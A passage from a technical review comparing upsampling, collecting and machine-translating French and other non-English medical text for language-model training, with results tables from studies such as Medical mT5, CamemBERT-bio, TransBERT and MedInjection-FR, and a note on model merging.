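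Ordinary further training on this text raised a small French encoder's average on eight medical tasks from 56.7 to 58.9. The average reached 61.6 when the model spent most of its training predicting the next token, then returned to filling in hidden words. English models gained less than a point from this change of method. Touchent and de la Clergerie think this is because the English starting model had probably already seen medical papers, whereas the French one had learned from general web pages. If they are right, extra French medical text is most valuable to a model that has seen very little of it. They didn't train a version without the upsampling, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from it.

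No one seems to have published a replication of the BE-French experiment, either with Spanish or Chinese papers in PubMed Central or with an archive in another science. The results might well differ in physics or chemistry, where papers contain more formulas and notation that are the same in every language. A model might therefore learn more of what it needs from English papers and gain less from repeated French ones.

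## Collecting and translating scientific text instead of repeating it

A developer who wants more French text can often collect or translate it instead of repeating what PubMed Central has. French sources hold about two billion tokens of openly licensed medical text, and machine translation can turn millions of English abstracts into French within weeks. Both give a model more to learn from than repetition does, but the benefits in published experiments are mostly modest. In one test, further training on two billion tokens of French medical text helped the smallest model slightly and did not improve the largest. It also made all the models worse at other subjects, until the researchers merged each one with its original version.

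### Medical text in four languages

In *Medical mT5*, García-Ferrero, Agerri and colleagues (2024) collected about 3 billion words of medical text in English, Spanish, French and Italian. PubMed supplied 968 million words of English but only 8.4 million of Spanish and 2.3 million of Italian. Most of the Spanish therefore came from a crawl of biomedical websites, and most of the Italian from web pages and drug leaflets.

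They continued training mT5, a general multilingual model, on this corpus. They used the Italian text twice and everything else once, which raised the Italian share from about 5% to 10%. In early trials, more passes over the corpus had worsened the results.

Four of their tests exist in all four languages. In one, models mark clinical terms, and in the other three they mark claims and evidence in abstracts. The table gives average F1 scores on these four tests for models with about 740 million parameters. SciFive is an English model trained on 78 billion words of science and medicine.

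| Language | Words of medical text collected | mT5 | Medical mT5 | SciFive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.1 billion | 66.0 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Spanish | 956 million | 67.1 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| French | 671 million | 66.4 | 72.7 | 71.4 |
| Italian | 145 million | 66.4 | 71.3 | 67.7 |

Scores in Italian rose almost 5 points with 145 million words of Italian text, so a fairly small collection can be worth having. García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't train a version without the Italian text, so some of that gain may have come from the other three languages. The improvement also didn't show in written answers. Doctors compared four models' answers in English, Spanish and French, and ranked each model best about equally often.

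### New French text against repeated French text

An older French experiment comes close to directly comparing repetition with collecting more text. *CamemBERT-bio* describes training CamemBERT further on 413 million words from journals, drug leaflets and clinical cases. The team trained a second version on a random tenth of this text. The paper gives the same 50,000-step schedule for both, so the second version appears to have been trained on each document ten times as often.

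On five tests of marking medical terms, training on the full corpus raised the average F1 score by 2.5 points, and training on a tenth of it raised the average by 1.1. On titles of scientific papers, the full corpus added 2.7 points and the tenth added nothing. New text was clearly better than more repetition here, but the repetition was extreme. Judging by the batch size, the model probably trained on the full corpus about ten times and on the smaller one about a hundred times. Repeating scarce French papers only ten times might compare better with new text.

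In *ModernCamemBERT-bio*, Touchent and Villemonte de la Clergerie describe collecting articles and theses from HAL and ISTEX, and pages from French Wikipedia, for the newer French encoder discussed in the last section. Some of the papers existed only as scanned PDFs, so the researchers used a language model to remove references and headers and correct misread letters. They compared 300 cleaned passages with the originals, and 94% matched on at least nine-tenths of their characters. A fifth of the training text consisted of textbook-style passages that a language model wrote from official French lists of diagnoses, procedures and drugs.

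Even in this collection, most of the text from articles was probably repeats, because upsampling for quality multiplied the articles by factors of 4.3 to 34.1.

The new encoder's average score was 23 points higher than CamemBERT-bio's, but 18 of those points came from the general French model it started from. That model accepts up to 8,192 tokens, while CamemBERT-bio accepts only 512, so longer documents were truncated for it. Medical training added the other 5 points, more than half of which came from the change in training method covered in the last section. CamemBERT-bio was still 2 to 3 points ahead on the two tests of marking terms.

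### Archives that could supply more

HAL is probably the largest openly licensed source of French medical papers. For *Is Biomedical Specialization Still Worth It?*, Mannion, Macaire and colleagues (2026) built a French medical corpus of 884 million words, all licensed for commercial use. About 27,000 HAL documents supplied 703 million of those words. The corpus contains 1.96 billion tokens, roughly twice the earlier estimate for all the non-English text in PubMed Central's open subset.

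SciELO, a network of open-access journals that began in Latin America, is an obvious source of Portuguese and Spanish text. Many of its articles appear in full in two or three languages. *A Large Parallel Corpus of Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Soares, Moreira and Becker, 2019) collects those whose licences allow adapted versions and matches the different language versions sentence by sentence. The corpus has about 85 million tokens of Portuguese but only about 13 million of Spanish. It covers every field, so only part of it is medical.

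Nearly all the Portuguese articles in this corpus also have an English version, because the corpus includes only articles that SciELO published in at least two languages. A model might learn more from the articles that SciELO publishes only in Spanish or Portuguese, since their findings may not be available in English.

The journals' own translations contain mistakes too. In one article, the Spanish for medical interns had become "boarding school students" in English.

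### Translating PubMed into French

Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026), in *TransBERT*, translated about 22 million PubMed abstracts into French with M2M-100, an open translation model. This produced 5.25 billion words, about five times the size of the largest earlier French medical corpus they compared it with. The translation took about 15 days on 32 chips. A later version of their software can translate the corpus into Spanish in seven days on six newer chips.

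In a trial on 1,000 abstracts, the translation model tended to repeat itself when given a whole abstract, probably because it was trained on pairs of single sentences. Knafou and colleagues therefore translated one sentence at a time. This was faster and mostly avoided the repetition, but the model could no longer use one sentence to interpret an ambiguous term in the next.

TransBERT is a new encoder trained only on the translated abstracts. It was compared with DrBERT, which was trained on native French medical text, and CamemBERT, which was trained on general French web pages. The last column shows results for a second version of TransBERT that splits words into tokens the way CamemBERT does.

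| Score | CamemBERT | DrBERT | TransBERT | TransBERT, CamemBERT's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts | 74.2 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 74.7 |
| Marking medical terms | 81.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| Judging similarity of sentences | 83.4 | 73.6 | 83.0 | 84.4 |

TransBERT had the best score on 10 of 15 sets of questions, though the lead was statistically significant on only four. It processed 13 times as many passages in training as DrBERT, so the results don't show that translated text is better than native text.

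The vocabulary seems to explain much of TransBERT's lead over CamemBERT. When TransBERT used CamemBERT's vocabulary, it was no better than CamemBERT at marking medical terms and only half a point better at sorting texts. Wada and colleagues also gained more from a new vocabulary than from upsampling in their Japanese experiment. A developer who continues training an existing model usually keeps its vocabulary, so they might miss this part of the gain.

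### German papers and hospital notes

The German study *The Word and the Way* mixed translated and native text in a corpus of 1.83 billion words. Translated American hospital notes make up 734 million of those words, and PubMed Central articles, nearly all translated, make up another 220 million. The team had two consumer graphics cards for translating the articles, so it used only those from the second half of 2020. It avoided later years partly because many of their papers were about Covid-19 or might contain AI-written prose.

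The team trained three versions of the ChristBERT encoder. One continued training from GeistBERT, a general German encoder. The other two started from scratch, one with GeistBERT's vocabulary and one with a new medical vocabulary. The table compares their F1 scores with those of three models trained without translated medical text.

| F1 score | Cancer notes | Heart patients' letters | Cancer guidelines | Animal-study summaries | Case reports |
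|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChristBERT, continued | 81.9 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 94.2 |
| ChristBERT, from scratch | 82.1 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| ChristBERT, new vocabulary | 84.7 | 90.4 | 77.0 | 88.3 | 92.2 |
| medBERT.de (medical) | 79.1 | 88.8 | 74.7 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| BioGottBERT (medical) | 77.7 | 89.5 | 75.3 | 88.1 | 93.6 |
| GeistBERT (general) | 77.7 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 80.7 | 92.6 |

On every test, at least one version of ChristBERT beat all three of the other models. But the winning version changed from test to test, and the version that continued training from GeistBERT did worse than GeistBERT itself on the animal-study summaries. The corpus included more than 870 million words originally written in German, and the team didn't train a version without the translations. The paper acknowledges that the contribution of the translated text is unclear.

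The published results also seem to contain copying errors, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In one apparent case, ChristBERT's precision, recall and F1 on the cancer guidelines are identical to GeistBERT's on the cancer notes.

As in the French project, longer inputs made the translations worse. NLLB, the model that translated the papers, repeated phrases incoherently, especially in complex medical sentences. The team limited inputs to 384 tokens to reduce the problem, but no medical professional checked the translations.

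### Translated text in other languages

In *Enriching Biomedical Knowledge for Low-resource Language Through Large-Scale Translation*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2022) trained a Vietnamese model on 20 million translated PubMed abstracts. The model achieved the best results at the time on two medical tests, one for summarising text and one for working out what abbreviations mean.

Knafou and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that compared translated text with native text. In a Japanese study, models trained on translated scientific abstracts extracted information better than models trained on native text from Wikipedia, but the translated set was about twice as large and came from a different kind of source. In a Basque study, training on text translated from Spanish worked no better than training on native Basque text, but adding the translations to the native text improved the results.

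*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) provides a more even comparison, using general text. Models for Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish were each trained on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or native web pages. The models trained on translated text scored about 15% higher in relative terms, and matched the others' final score after only about 28 billion tokens. In Swedish, the choice among three translation systems made almost no difference.

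The translated text may have given better results because the pages it was translated from were better, even if translation did some harm. If the tests were translations, they could also have favoured models trained on translated text. A general test is unlikely to reveal whether a model has learned the wrong name for a drug.

### Native, translated and synthetic questions

*MedInjection-FR* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of French data at equal size for instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning that comes after pre-training. The findings may therefore not apply to pre-training on scientific papers.

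They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 33,493 multiple-choice questions from each source or mixture. The native questions came mainly from French exams and French Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini produced the translated set from English questions, and GPT-4o wrote the synthetic set from French case reports and abstracts. The table shows the percentage of questions that each version of the model answered entirely correctly.

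| Training questions | Several right answers | One right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.4 | 56.2 | 37.3 |
| Native | 27.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 |
| Translated | 18.0 | 54.9 | 36.4 |
| Synthetic | 12.7 | 46.7 | 29.7 |
| Native and translated | 25.7 | 57.1 | 41.4 |
| Native and synthetic | 24.3 | 54.2 | 39.3 |
| Translated and synthetic | 18.4 | 54.0 | 36.2 |
| All three | 26.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

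Native questions were the best single source, but an even mix of native and translated questions did slightly better. That mix had half as many native questions, so translated data can replace some of the native data. Translated questions alone didn't improve on the original model.

The native questions helped only on questions with several right answers, and lowered the score by 2.5 points on questions with one. Most questions in the English sources have one right answer, so part of the native advantage may come from practice with the format of French exams rather than from better medical French.

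On open questions, the AI model that graded the answers scored every trained version lower than the original model. The original model's answers were about 28 times as long as the reference answers. The grader may have rewarded their length, although Belmadani and colleagues found no consistent link between length and score.

### When two billion tokens of French barely help

Mannion and colleagues continued pre-training four sizes of Qwen3, an open general model, on their French medical corpus. Their results cast doubt on whether such training is still worthwhile. They tested each model on medicine and seven other subjects, such as business and law, in French and English. The detailed results come from a checkpoint one-third of the way through training, which they picked because it improved on the most tests. This probably makes the medical models look slightly better than they are.

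They then merged each medical model with its original. Merging combines the parameters of two models without any more training. Their method, spherical linear interpolation, treats each set of parameters as a vector and picks a point on the arc between them:

w = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] × w₀ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] × w₁

Here w₀ is the original model, w₁ the medical one, θ the angle between them, and t how far along the arc the merged model lies. When the two models are very similar, as they usually are after a short run of further training, the result is almost an ordinary weighted average.

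The table gives averages of the paper's scores, weighted by the number of questions. The averages use 44.9% for the largest model's French philosophy score before training, on the assumption that the printed 4.9% is a misprint.

| Accuracy (%) | French medicine | English medicine | French, other subjects | English, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Original | 31.7 | 42.7 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
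| After French medical text | 34.6 | 38.2 | 14.1 | 19.3 |
| Merged | 33.7 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 23.7 |
| **1.7 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Original | 45.0 | 54.6 | 27.4 | 34.9 |
| After French medical text | 45.5 | 51.9 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Merged | 47.0 | 54.7 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| **4 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Original | 57.5 | 67.1 | 42.2 | 49.1 |
| After French medical text | 58.1 | 65.4 | 38.8 | 45.8 |
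| Merged | 59.9 | 67.4 | 42.4 | 48.6 |
| **8 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Original | 66.0 | 71.6 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| After French medical text | 64.5 | 69.9 | 46.4 | 53.8 |
| Merged | 65.9 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 54.7 |

Before merging, French medical accuracy rose by 3 points in the smallest model, hardly changed in the next two and fell by 1.5 points in the largest. Accuracy fell in all the other groups of tests, including French questions on other subjects. The medical training therefore somewhat reduced the models' general ability in both French and English.

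Merging reversed most of these losses. It also left the three smaller models about 2 points better at French medicine than the originals, while the largest scored about the same as its original. The paper reports no significant declines after merging, but in its scores the smallest model's accuracy on French computer science questions fell from 19.5% to 12.7%.

The gains in French medicine are uncertain. Mannion and colleagues made 56 comparisons there and counted eight significant changes, seven of them gains. But they called a change significant whenever the one-standard-error ranges around the two scores didn't overlap. If the scores were independent, chance alone would produce about nine such changes. The expected number is lower because the models answered the same questions, but a few of the gains could easily be due to chance.

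The French medical tests are also translations of English exam questions, so they may not measure what a model learns from native French text, such as how French doctors write or which treatments French guidelines recommend. The training mix contained almost no English or general text, and replaying some might have prevented part of the damage.

Still, if two billion tokens of new French medical text barely help a strong general model, upsampling a much smaller set of French papers is unlikely to help it more. Small models seem to have more to gain, and they matter to hospitals that can't send patients' records to an outside company.

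### Choosing between repetition, collection and translation

No published study seems to compare upsampling with translation on the same training budget, but the amount of text available for each differs greatly. A developer with a budget of 33.6 billion tokens, as in Touchent and colleagues' *Biomed-Enriched*, would need about 3.4 billion tokens of French to make up a tenth of it.

| Source of French | Approximate tokens available | Readings needed |
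|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, if French is a ninth of its non-English text | 0.1 billion | 34 |
| French medical corpus by Mannion and colleagues | 2 billion | 1.7 |
| Translated PubMed abstracts | More than 5 billion | Less than 1 |

Chai and Xiong found that, for a fixed number of training tokens, repeated text led to a higher loss than new text at every model size they tested. Models trained on a small text repeated 32 times had a final loss 1.6 to 3.7 times as high as models trained only on new text. Repeating only a tenth of the training text should do much less harm, but by the 34th repetition the model would probably have been learning little from the French part.

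Translation adds many new sentences but few new facts if the model is also trained on the English originals. It mainly teaches the model to express in French what the English papers already cover. Articles originally written in French can also add facts, such as which drugs are sold in France, so they are the better choice where they exist. Translation is more useful for a language such as Vietnamese, which has few medical papers to collect.

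Upsampling requires no preparation. Translating PubMed's abstracts takes about 1,000 chip-hours with the newer software, about an eighth of what Touchent and colleagues used for a single training run, although the chips may not be equivalent. Collecting text takes less computing than translating it, but more work on licences and damaged PDFs. Touchent and Villemonte de la Clergerie couldn't release their full corpus because some sources don't allow it.

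Repeating existing text adds no new errors, though it also repeats any text labeled with the wrong language. A translation system that consistently mistranslates a term can introduce the same error thousands of times, and both large translation projects had trouble with repeated phrases. Clinicians would catch some of these problems if they read a sample in the target language before training.

The risk to other abilities probably depends more on how much French the developer adds than on where it comes from. Giving French a tenth of the budget displaces the same amount of English whether the text is collected, translated or repeated, though repetition adds a risk of overfitting. Mannion and colleagues trained on French alone, so keeping 90% of the mix in English should do less harm to the model's English. Performance in subjects outside medicine could still fall, because the English papers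 in PubMed Central are also nearly all medical or biological.
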